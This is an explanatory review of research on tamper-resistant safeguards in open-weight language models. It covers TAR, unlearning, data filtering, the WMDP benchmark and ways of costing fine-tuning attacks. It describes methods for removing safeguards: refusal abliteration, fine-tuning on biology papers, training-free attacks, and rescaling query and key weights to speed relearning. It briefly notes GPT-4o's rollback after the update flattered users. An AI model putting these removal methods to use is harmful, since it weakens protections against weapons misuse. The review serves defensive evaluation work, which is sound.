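# Threat models and success criteria for tamper-resistant open-weight safeguards

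## Open weights, built-in safeguards and tampering

A large language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets their values. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, change it and pass it on. Some developers therefore train safeguards into the weights before release, so that the model refuses to help with a weapon, for example, or does not know how. Tampering means changing the weights, or the model's internal activity while it runs, to undo a safeguard or add a harmful capability. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard still holds after tampering within a stated budget.

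Bengio and colleagues place AI models on a scale of openness. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, users can reach it through an app, through an interface that lets their own software send it requests, or through a service that adapts it for them on the developer's machines. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are more open still, because their weights are available online. Most such releases are not open source in the usual sense, because the developer withholds the training data and training code.

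There are good reasons to publish weights. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and open weights let people without that money adapt one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, on their own computers, without sending patients' data to anyone. Outside researchers can also look for flaws that the developer missed. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks.

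### Why the safeguard has to be in the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards outside the model instead of relying on the model alone. It can filter out dangerous requests and answers, check who its customers are, monitor how they use the service and close accounts.

A developer can publish filters with a model's weights, but users can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer also can't see what anyone asks a copy that runs on somebody else's computer. The only safeguards left are those built into the weights, and users can change the weights too.

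Many people remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper said that about 7,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face had been explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. After OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, hundreds of "abliterated" versions, which have had their refusals removed, appeared, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Removing refusals once took time and deep expertise, but WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes it as dramatically more accessible in 2026. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing safeguards against modification, distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for some ordinary purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards.

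Releasing weights is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded over 3 million times a month. Hosting platforms can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. A safeguard in published weights is therefore exposed to every attack invented after release, and the developer cannot count on a patch reaching copies already downloaded.

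### Training and retraining

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next token in a body of text, which for current models contains trillions of tokens. Models acquire most of their core knowledge from this text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, but an attacker can use it for other purposes.

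Both kinds of training proceed in steps. In each step, the training program takes a small group of examples, called a batch, measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

The figures in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtered training data, make these units concrete. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, then attacked them by fine-tuning on biology papers in batches of 16 passages of 2,048 tokens each. Each step therefore covered about 33,000 tokens, and the whole attack took 305 million tokens, or a little over 9,000 steps (they round it to 10,000). The attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining.

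Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights has nearly 17 million entries. A low-rank correction to it could be the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000 entries, less than 1% of the original number. Training so few numbers takes less memory, so an attacker can use cheaper hardware. O'Brien and colleagues ran their attack twice with low-rank fine-tuning and twice on all the weights.

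### Refusing and not knowing

The most common safeguard is refusal. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests in general. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay in place underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them. If that is right, an attacker who wants to undo refusal only has to change when the model answers, without teaching it the underlying subject, such as virology.

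The alternative is to ensure that the model lacks the knowledge. One way is unlearning, which tries to remove it after training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, fine-tuned models so that their internal activity on hazardous text moved toward that of a novice, while a second term in the training objective kept their activity on ordinary text where it was. On WMDP, the paper's new multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the biology score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They also tried an automated attack that searches for a prompt to force out the answer. In a small trial on a larger model, with one biology question and one cybersecurity question, the attack needed fewer than 50 steps against the original model but had produced only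 gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps.

Li and colleagues state that their method does not prevent relearning in open models. The safeguard held against someone who could only choose the prompt but failed against someone who could retrain the weights, so whether it works depends on which of the two it is meant to stop.

Filtering acts earlier, on the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues listed terms from biothreat-related papers and, in their stricter version, removed every document that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A less strict version used a small classifier to keep flagged but harmless documents in the last phase of training. An attacker must then supply material that the model has never seen, and the filtered models resisted fine-tuning for much longer than models that had undergone unlearning. However, *Removing Information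 Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

Data filtering has other limits as a safeguard. Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that theirs answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Filtering also seems to suit some harms better than others. The review by Casper and colleagues reports durable results for whole fields of science or engineering, but poor ones for simple tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can relearn from very little data. Developers can combine filtering with refusal training, or with methods such as TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering.

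### WMDP and what it measures

Many tampering experiments measure an attack's success by a rise in the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark* had 4,157 questions, and the published version has 3,668.

WMDP tests dangerous knowledge by proxy, because an open test of how to build a weapon would itself spread that knowledge. Its questions instead cover precursors, neighbouring topics and single components. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed whatever its specialists flagged as sensitive. The team kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set. The models it tested scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent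 evidence that WMDP tracks more dangerous knowledge of the same kind.

A score on the WMDP benchmark is not evidence of a model's ability to cause harm. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that misuse would require, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge. The benchmark is also a flawed test of knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. For their own experiments, they removed every question that three other models could guess from the answer choices alone, which left 868 questions.

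A model that scores well on biology benchmarks may not help novices much in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. All had internet access, and about half also had the leading models of the day, which the researchers chose for their strong results on biology benchmarks. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the success rate with models at 1.4 times the rate without them, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

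Results differ for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Models have improved a good deal since mid-2025, so the laboratory trial does not establish what a novice could do with a current one, but it does show that strong benchmark results do not necessarily carry over to laboratory work. When an attack brings a WMDP score back up, the attacker has recovered test knowledge, but the score does not measure how much danger comes with it.

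### From whether to how much

Nobody expects a safeguard to survive unlimited retraining. Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a defence can at most make this "sufficiently onerous". This is because no property of the published weights can stop someone with the data and computing power to pretrain a model from overwriting them entirely, or from ignoring them and starting afresh. A defence can still affect the tampering cost, which is the total resources an attacker needs to recover a stated level of harmful capability.

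Any safe can be opened, so a good one comes with a rating for how long it resists a particular kind of attack, such as thirty minutes against a skilled person with hand tools and an electric drill. The rating is based on a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what resources they have. Here the attacker is a burglar who wants the contents and can reach the door but does not know the combination. The attacker's resources are called the attacker budget. For the burglar, these are tools, time and skill, and for someone tampering with a model, they are compute, data and expertise. The success criterion is the amount of resources an attack must require for the safeguard to count as having worked. Thirty minutes may be enough if a guard comes past every twenty. A burglar with a cutting torch might need only five minutes, but the rating would still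 be correct because it does not cover torches.

*TamperBench* supplies part of such a specification for language models. Its attacker has full access to the weights and internal activity and may modify the model by any method. The attack succeeds if the model complies with more unsafe requests while largely keeping its general abilities. The paper does not specify how many resources a successful attack should require.

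The time between a guard's rounds determines how long a safe must resist a burglar. Nobody checks on a downloaded model, so an attacker can work on it for years and, once the safeguards are removed, share copies without them. A success criterion for open weights therefore has to base the required resistance on something else: the cost of training a comparable model, the cost of getting the same help from another open model, or a particular attacker's budget.

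## What a claim of tamper resistance has to specify

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and set out its threat model in a single paragraph. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) later chose TAR as a test case in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, partly because that threat model was clear, although it still leaves much unspecified.

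### TAR's threat model, sentence by sentence

The defender releases a model with a safeguard and wants it to score well on a safety measure and on a test of general ability. The safety score should also stay high after an attack. For hazardous knowledge, the safety measure is the share of WMDP questions that the model gets wrong. The defender states no goal for general ability after an attack, and Tamirisa and colleagues write in their limitations that preserving it is the attacker's responsibility.

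The attacker has "unrestricted access" to the weights and can modify them directly. For an open-weight model this is hardly an assumption.

The attacker is also "compute-bounded", and tries to push the safety score as low as possible within "reasonable compute limits, such as fine-tuning for 500 steps". The figure of 500 is an example, and the paper does not derive it from the compute available to any particular attacker. The amount of work in a step also depends on the batch size. TAR's tests used batches of 32, 64 and 128 examples, so 500 steps could mean anywhere from 16,000 to 64,000 examples.

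A claim also has to specify the kind of attack. The threat model covers only fine-tuning and excludes jailbreaking (writing prompts that get around a safeguard). It does not mention other ways of changing a model. Casper and colleagues also count steering (shifting the model's internal activity while it runs), model editing and pruning (deleting some of the weights) as tampering.

Finally, Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, since someone with that much could train their own model. O'Brien and colleagues ran an attack that took 9,000 steps and used 1/1,800 of the pretraining tokens. That is well over the example of 500 steps but far below a significant fraction of pretraining, so it is unclear whether TAR's claim covers this attack.

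### What the tests found

TAR first scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text. It then repeatedly simulates 64-step fine-tuning attacks, adjusting the weights after each round so that the attacked copy's next-token predictions on such text stay as uncertain as possible. The hope is that training against short attacks will make the model resist longer ones too.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the result with up to 26 fine-tuning set-ups, each running for 500 steps by default. On WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them, while models protected with four other methods all returned to above 61%. Against 24 attacks in each subject, the TAR models averaged 27.1% in chemistry and 28.6% in cybersecurity.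 TAR also lowered the models' general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

These results are from the revised paper. The first version claimed resistance to 5,000 steps and tested 28 attackers. Qi and colleagues reran three of its 1,000-step attacks on the published model, five times each, with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples. The paper had originally reported that two of the three failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The original numbers fell within the spread of the new ones, so repeating the same attack a few times was enough to break the defence.

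Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to a bug in the data-shuffling code, which had limited the test attacks to data orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing it, they found that resistance at 1,000 steps varied from run to run, but resistance at 500 steps was consistent against nearly all their attackers. The current version of the paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

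The number of attackers also suggests more variety than the tests had. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attackers in the biology tests fine-tuned on the same dataset with different settings. Two used low-rank fine-tuning, and both broke the safeguard. A real attacker would choose one of those two attacks, but they barely affect the average over all 28.

### Recovery time and two kinds of guarantee

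In their October 2026 paper on removing information, Rosati and colleagues give a formal definition of what an attacker has to overcome. An attack procedure, A, fixes which weights the attacker trains, the rule and step size for updating them, and how the attacker draws examples at random. The released weights are θ, and θₜ are the weights after t steps. L(θₜ) is the model's average error on the attacker's dataset, so a low value means that the model has learned what the attacker is teaching it. Because random draws make every run different, E[L(θₜ)] is the average of this error over runs. The threshold ε is the error at which the attack counts as a success. The recovery time, τ, is then:

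τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

If the error never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite.

A guarantee is a lower bound, B, on the number of steps recovery takes. Rosati and colleagues call a guarantee attack-relative if it covers only one procedure, A, so that B ≤ τ(θ; A). They call it robust if it covers a family of procedures, in which case B can be no larger than the recovery time of the fastest procedure in the family.

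A model with a single weight, adapted from one of their examples, shows how far apart the two can be. The developer releases the weight, a, at 0, and the harmful ability needs it to be 1. The error is L = ½(a − 1)², which is 0.5 at release. The attack succeeds when the error falls to ε = 0.005, which puts a within 0.1 of its target. Each step of ordinary gradient descent closes a share of the remaining gap equal to the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the gap after t steps is 0.99 to the power t, which first drops below 0.1 at step 230. The developer can truthfully guarantee 200 steps against this attack.

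If the family is widened to include every step size up to 1, the best robust guarantee falls to one step. A step size of 0.1 succeeds after 22 steps, and a step size of 1 closes the whole gap in one. The released weight is unchanged, and the guarantee of 200 steps still holds for the procedure it originally covered.

The same thing happens with real methods. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduce SpecDef, which alters a model's weights so that its outputs stay the same but ordinary training becomes very slow. They prove that it works against someone who trains the model in the usual way, but also that an attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore fast training with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. A robust guarantee is of little use in security unless its family of attackers includes adaptive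 ones, who know the defence and pick an attack to suit it.

The definition favors the defender more than it appears to. It averages over runs, but an attacker can run the attack five times and keep the best result, as Qi and colleagues did. That takes five times as much compute, which may still be very little. The definition also counts only training steps, so it leaves out any preparation beforehand. Rosati and colleagues note that a guarantee about compute has to state the compute used for preparation separately. They made a filtered model relearn faster by rescaling some of its weights before the attack, which took little compute.

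### Five items

Most of what a claim has to state follows from this definition. The procedure A, or the family it belongs to, is the attack family. The number of steps is a budget. L and ε together fix which capability the attacker recovers and how much of it. Rosati and colleagues also allow for a limit on how much general usefulness the model may lose during a successful attack. The definition contains no time horizon, because t counts training steps and not months. TAR's threat model and tests fill in the five items only in part:

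| Item | What the claim has to state | TAR's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attack family | Which kinds of tampering it covers, and whether the attacker knows the defence | Fine-tuning only |
| Budget | What the attacker may spend, including preparation and repeated tries | "Reasonable", for example 500 steps |
| Capability recovered | Which ability, on which test, and the level that counts as recovery | WMDP score, with no pass mark |
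| Usefulness kept | How much general ability the attacked model may lose | No requirement |
| Time horizon | How long after release the claim should hold | None |

Showing that a safeguard withstands one attack budget gives little reason to think it withstands a larger one. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, for instance one who moves the weights only a short distance. They applied six of the defences to four models and kept fine-tuning on harmful examples at three learning rates (the step size in the example above). In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the models throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model. Zloczower and colleagues also repeat advice from earlier research on attacks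 against machine learning, which is to double the attacker's steps and check that the result stays the same. There are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

*TamperBench* shows how much a defence's measured success can depend on the strength of the attack. The benchmark's harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully a model complies with harmful requests. Under a weak attack, of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with or without tuning. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but according to the review by Casper and colleagues, the most that other researchers' tests have confirmed is several hundred.

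The capability matters as much as the budget. Tamirisa and colleagues also built a version of TAR that protects refusals instead of restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against it and 72.5% against an ordinary model with refusal training, a small gain that the WMDP results alone would not lead a reader to expect. How a capability is measured can matter too. Qi and colleagues found that the first published TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP biology in the standard format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A corrected model no longer had this weakness.

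A claim of tamper resistance has to specify how useful the model must remain after an attack, because removing safeguards can also damage the model's general abilities. When *TamperBench* searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without regard to anything else, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with dangerous requests but is probably not much help with them. *TamperBench* therefore counts only attacks that lower this score by at most 10%. Relaxing the limit to 20% let the attacks reach higher harmfulness scores, so the measured tamper resistance depends on the limit chosen.

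Some defences aim for this kind of damage, and TAR partly works this way. In the cases where it kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, general knowledge was low as well. This is a legitimate defence, since a ruined model is no use to the attacker. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that innocent users whose data contains some of the restricted material could ruin their own copies in the same way. The limit on lost ability also needs a baseline. *TamperBench* measured the TAR model at about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original model. Some of the drop came from badly formatted answers, but most came from wrong ones. For TAR, keeping 90% of the released model's ability would therefore be a much lower bar than keeping 90% of the original's.

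A claim of tamper resistance has to specify a time horizon, because readers may otherwise assume that the resistance is permanent. The TAR paper's claim of resistance to 5,000 steps lasted four months, from the paper's first version in August 2024 until Qi and colleagues published their tests in December. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves write that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but "can eventually be circumvented".

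### One safeguard at five learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR version of Llama-3.1-8B to restore its biology knowledge, trying five learning rates and keeping the rest of the attack the same. The learning rate is part of the attack procedure, so it belongs under the first item in the table.

The safeguard passed at the lowest rate, where the model's WMDP biology score rose from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. At each of the four higher rates, the score rose above 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps, depending on the rate. A claim that the safeguard resists 500 steps of fine-tuning would therefore be true only at the lowest rate.

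The pass at the lowest rate is also partly due to the weakness of the attack. At that rate, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues was still at 55.8% after 510 steps, whereas at the higher rates it exceeded 60% within 40 steps. TAR did clearly better than that method at every rate. It does slow the attacker down, but it is a mistake to present the slowest attack as typical.

Attackers can try several learning rates, which is routine in machine learning and takes little compute when attacks are this short. A claim of tamper resistance can reasonably exclude attackers who lack data or computers, but not those who try more than one setting. *TamperBench* runs 40 trials of each attack with different settings and reports the most harmful result that stays within the limit on how much ability the model can lose.

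### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR's restriction to fine-tuning was a reasonable start, because fine-tuning is the most flexible way to change a model and can add knowledge as well as remove refusals. Qi and colleagues accept such narrow claims as long as their scope is stated. But an attacker will use whichever method is easiest, so the difficulty of tampering is the difficulty of the easiest method that works. If something easier than fine-tuning removes the safeguard, making fine-tuning harder doesn't make tampering harder.

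Research suggests that this is often the case. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two well-known training-free attacks on models protected by TAR and by SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Without an attack, the protected models complied with few harmful requests, fewer than 10% in most tests. Under attack, they complied with 16% to 96%, depending on the model and the test. TAR generally held up better than SEAM.

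The exact figures may overstate the attack's success. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of the original 64, which may have made the models less resistant. Their headline figures also count a request as answered if any of many variants of the attack got an answer, though a few variants chosen in advance achieved most of that success.

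*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern in three other models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one with safety built in during pretraining. Harmful responses increased substantially under attacks that manipulated the prompt or the model's internal activity without changing its weights. The paper calls resistance to harmful fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance and recommends testing at all three levels before release. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests.

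How much this matters depends on whether the safeguard makes the model refuse or removes its knowledge, since an intervention without training can only bring out what is already in the weights. The models that Kuo and colleagues tested had learned to refuse. TAR's main version is supposed to restrict knowledge, which would make its focus on fine-tuning easier to defend. But Qi and colleagues largely restored its WMDP biology score by fine-tuning on data that TAR is designed to let the model keep. That data should not have taught the model the restricted knowledge, so that knowledge was probably still in the weights.

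*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a model that gives falsified answers to dangerous questions once somebody has stripped out its refusals. Its threat model covers several ways of removing refusals directly from the weights, but leaves out fine-tuning on harmful material that the attacker knows to be correct, because an attacker with such material already has what the defence is meant to withhold. The threat model therefore limits the attacker's information. An attacker who collected 64 answers to each request and could check every element perfectly would get a fully correct procedure for about 42% of the requests put to one model, though few attackers could check that well. Both TAR and *Fool's Gold* could be called tamper-resistant, even though *Fool's Gold* excludes fine-tuning on correct harmful text, which is the central case for TAR.

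## Measuring the attacker's compute: steps, tokens, operations and dollars

TAR's example budget is 500 fine-tuning steps, and steps are the most common unit in this research. They are easy to count because training software logs them, but the number of steps alone does not determine how much computation an attack takes or what it costs. Other papers count training examples, tokens, arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. Casper and colleagues list this variety of measures among the problems that existing test frameworks have not fully solved.

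### From steps to operations

An attack with more steps can cover far fewer examples if its batches are smaller. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the fine-tuning attacks in ten earlier papers. The longest, by Łucki and colleagues, ran for 3,000 steps with one example per step, so it covered 3,000 examples. TAR's tests covered up to 64,000 examples in 500 steps.

Examples also differ in length, from a short question to a passage of 2,048 tokens, so tokens are a better measure of how much text an attacker trains on. Tokens still leave out the size of the model. For each token, training performs about six arithmetic operations per weight: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, then about twice as much work to calculate how the weights should change. This gives a standard approximation:

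operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The same text therefore takes ten times as many operations on a model with 70 billion weights as on one with 7 billion. The factor of six applies to fine-tuning all the weights. Low-rank fine-tuning skips most of the last part of the calculation, so its factor is closer to four. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only that fraction counts.

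Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* for measuring attacks in operations because the count does not depend on the chip, the software or the batching, all of which can change running time by orders of magnitude. A conversion factor for the particular hardware or rental contract then turns the count into hours or dollars. Counting operations also covers attacks that a step budget misses, such as those in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which involve no training and so take zero steps however much computation they use.

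Changing the unit of measurement does not correct for a badly chosen attack. The learning rate changes how many steps an attack needs but not the work in each step, so a poorly chosen learning rate overstates the operations and dollars needed to remove a safeguard as well as the steps.

### The Deep Ignorance attack in four units

*Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data, reports enough detail to make all these conversions. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch with the same architecture and settings. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens from web pages, then 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers and instructions. Where the filter removed documents, they repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in the filtering, so any consistent difference between them should be due to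 it.

Before any attack, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% on the 868 biology questions that are hard to guess from the answer choices alone, and the strictly filtered model scored 34.7%. In a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%.

The attack fine-tuned each model for two passes over about 24,000 biology papers. These papers were unusually useful to an attacker because the WMDP questions come from the same collection. Every model improved, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens. They also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning.

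These results average four runs, but an attacker would keep the best run. O'Brien and colleagues also expect that other attacks could get more out of their models.

How large the attack was compared with pretraining depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Attack | Pretraining | Attack as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | about 9,300 | about 131,000 | 7% |
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.055% |
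| Operations | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.055% |
| Chip-hours | 34 | about 15,600 | 0.22% |

The figure in steps overstates the attacker's compute because each pretraining step covered about 4.2 million tokens, 128 times as many as a step of the attack. The attacker spent far less than 7% of the cost of pretraining, an amount that would have been a serious investment.

The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or about 34 chip-hours, and pretraining took about five days on 128 H100s. The H200 and H100 have the same peak arithmetic speed, but pretraining performed nearly four times as many useful operations per chip-hour, probably because large training runs are worth optimising carefully. At pretraining's efficiency, the attack would have needed about 9 chip-hours.

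The gap between operations and time is even wider for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues report that their most expensive filtering pipeline added less than 1% to the operations of training a model, but it took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the chip-hours of a pretraining run. Part of the filtering is looking up words in a list, which the AI chips don't help with, and anyone renting chips by the hour pays for them even when they are idle.

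O'Brien and colleagues put pretraining at 3.14 × 10²² operations, more than the table does, mainly because their software recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. They use a factor of 8.32 where the standard formula uses 6. Either factor is reasonable, but a comparison has to use the same one on both sides.

### What the attack costs in dollars

An attack that takes 34 chip-hours costs $68 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, $102 at $3, and $136 at $4. Prices vary between providers and change over time, so a dollar figure is only meaningful with the hourly price and the date.

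The published estimates differ partly for this reason. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at about $200, or nearly $6 per chip-hour. Casper and colleagues write that attacks of thousands of steps may cost "tens of dollars" and take only minutes. For this attack, that cost would require a price below $3 per chip-hour. The *Deep Ignorance* attack averaged 6.6 seconds per step, so a thousand steps took nearly two hours. An attack could realistically take minutes with a smaller model, shorter passages or more chips.

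An ordinary individual could afford any of these amounts. By comparison, a single pretraining run would cost about $47,000 at $3 per chip-hour, and the contract for all the project's pretraining compute cost $476,000.

The safeguard withstood $200 of attack in one test, since the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one when the attack ended. The essay is therefore not quite right to describe the $200 as the cost of undoing the safeguard. Full recovery by the same method would cost more, though a better method might cost less, and the test gives no lower limit on that cost.

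The models in the study are also small. The essay treats the cost of an attack as the cost per step times the number of steps. Each step costs about ten times as much for a model ten times as large, so a $200 attack would cost about $2,000 if the number of steps stayed the same. But larger models usually learn more from each example and may be better at reconstructing filtered knowledge from related material, so an attacker might need fewer steps. The essay's author knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size, for any safeguard.

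### Whether 10,000 steps is enough

O'Brien and colleagues concede that, in absolute terms, 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is not very much fine-tuning. An attacker equipped for 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, another 3,000 steps would take 11 chip-hours, or $33 at $3 per chip-hour.

They think a lack of good training data may hinder attackers more than a lack of compute. In a summary of the study, they claim only tamper resistance, not "tamper-robustness", because they do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited high-quality data. They hope it is enough against attackers who have little of that data.

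Their test of success was whether a filtered model still scored below the unfiltered one after the attack. This is a sensible way to find out whether filtering helps, but it does not establish a minimum amount of compute that an attacker would need. The two models started only 8.5 percentage points apart on the multiple-choice questions, and a filtered model that regained 7 of those points would still pass.

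### Changing the weights without changing the model

Rosati and colleagues, whose October 2026 paper defines recovery time, argue that the number of steps depends on which weights represent a model, a factor unrelated to the knowledge it contains. Different sets of weights can represent the same model, and some sets train faster than others.

The method uses the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that computes how much each token should draw on the others by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If all the query weights are multiplied by 8 and all the key weights are divided by 8, the products stay the same, and so do the model's outputs. However, training adjusts the query and key weights separately, so the same training step now has a different effect.

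For example, suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a × b, with a = 4 and b = 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a small step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 17. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output at 4 but raises the sum to 64.25, so the output changes almost four times as fast. Halving a and doubling b instead lowers the sum to 8, so the output changes less than half as fast.

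Rosati and colleagues applied this to the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They set aside 100 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions and fine-tuned the models on the rest, four at a time, for 293 steps. They ran each version three times with the questions in a different order and measured accuracy every 25 steps. The last column gives the median number of steps before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%:

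| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, queries × 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, queries ÷ 24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling takes a single pass over the query and key weights and needs no data or training. It made the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions and closed more than half the gap on the held-out ones. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had lost no knowledge.

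The experiment does not support Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artifact of how the weights are written. The two models are level only on questions they had just been trained on, where a model can improve by memorising answers. On the held-out questions, the filtered model was still 6 points behind. With 100 questions, three runs and standard deviations between runs of 2 to 5 points, that gap could be real or due to chance.

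Rosati and colleagues also kept the WMDP questions that are easy to guess from the answer choices, about a third of the total. The filtered model scored 45.3%, about what it would score by always picking the longest answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how the test works.

The attack was also much smaller than the original. It had 3% as many steps, and each step covered four short questions instead of 16 long passages. Even at 200 tokens per question, it would total about 234,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody has shown what rescaling does over the longer attack, or when the attacker trains on papers. The theory behind rescaling covers plain gradient descent, but the more elaborate training methods that most people use need a separate analysis.

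Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. If the same trick also speeds up the unfiltered model, filtering might regain some of its advantage. By their own reasoning, a guarantee has to hold for the fastest version an attacker can easily reach, so a fair test of filtering would compare the fastest filtered model with the fastest unfiltered one.

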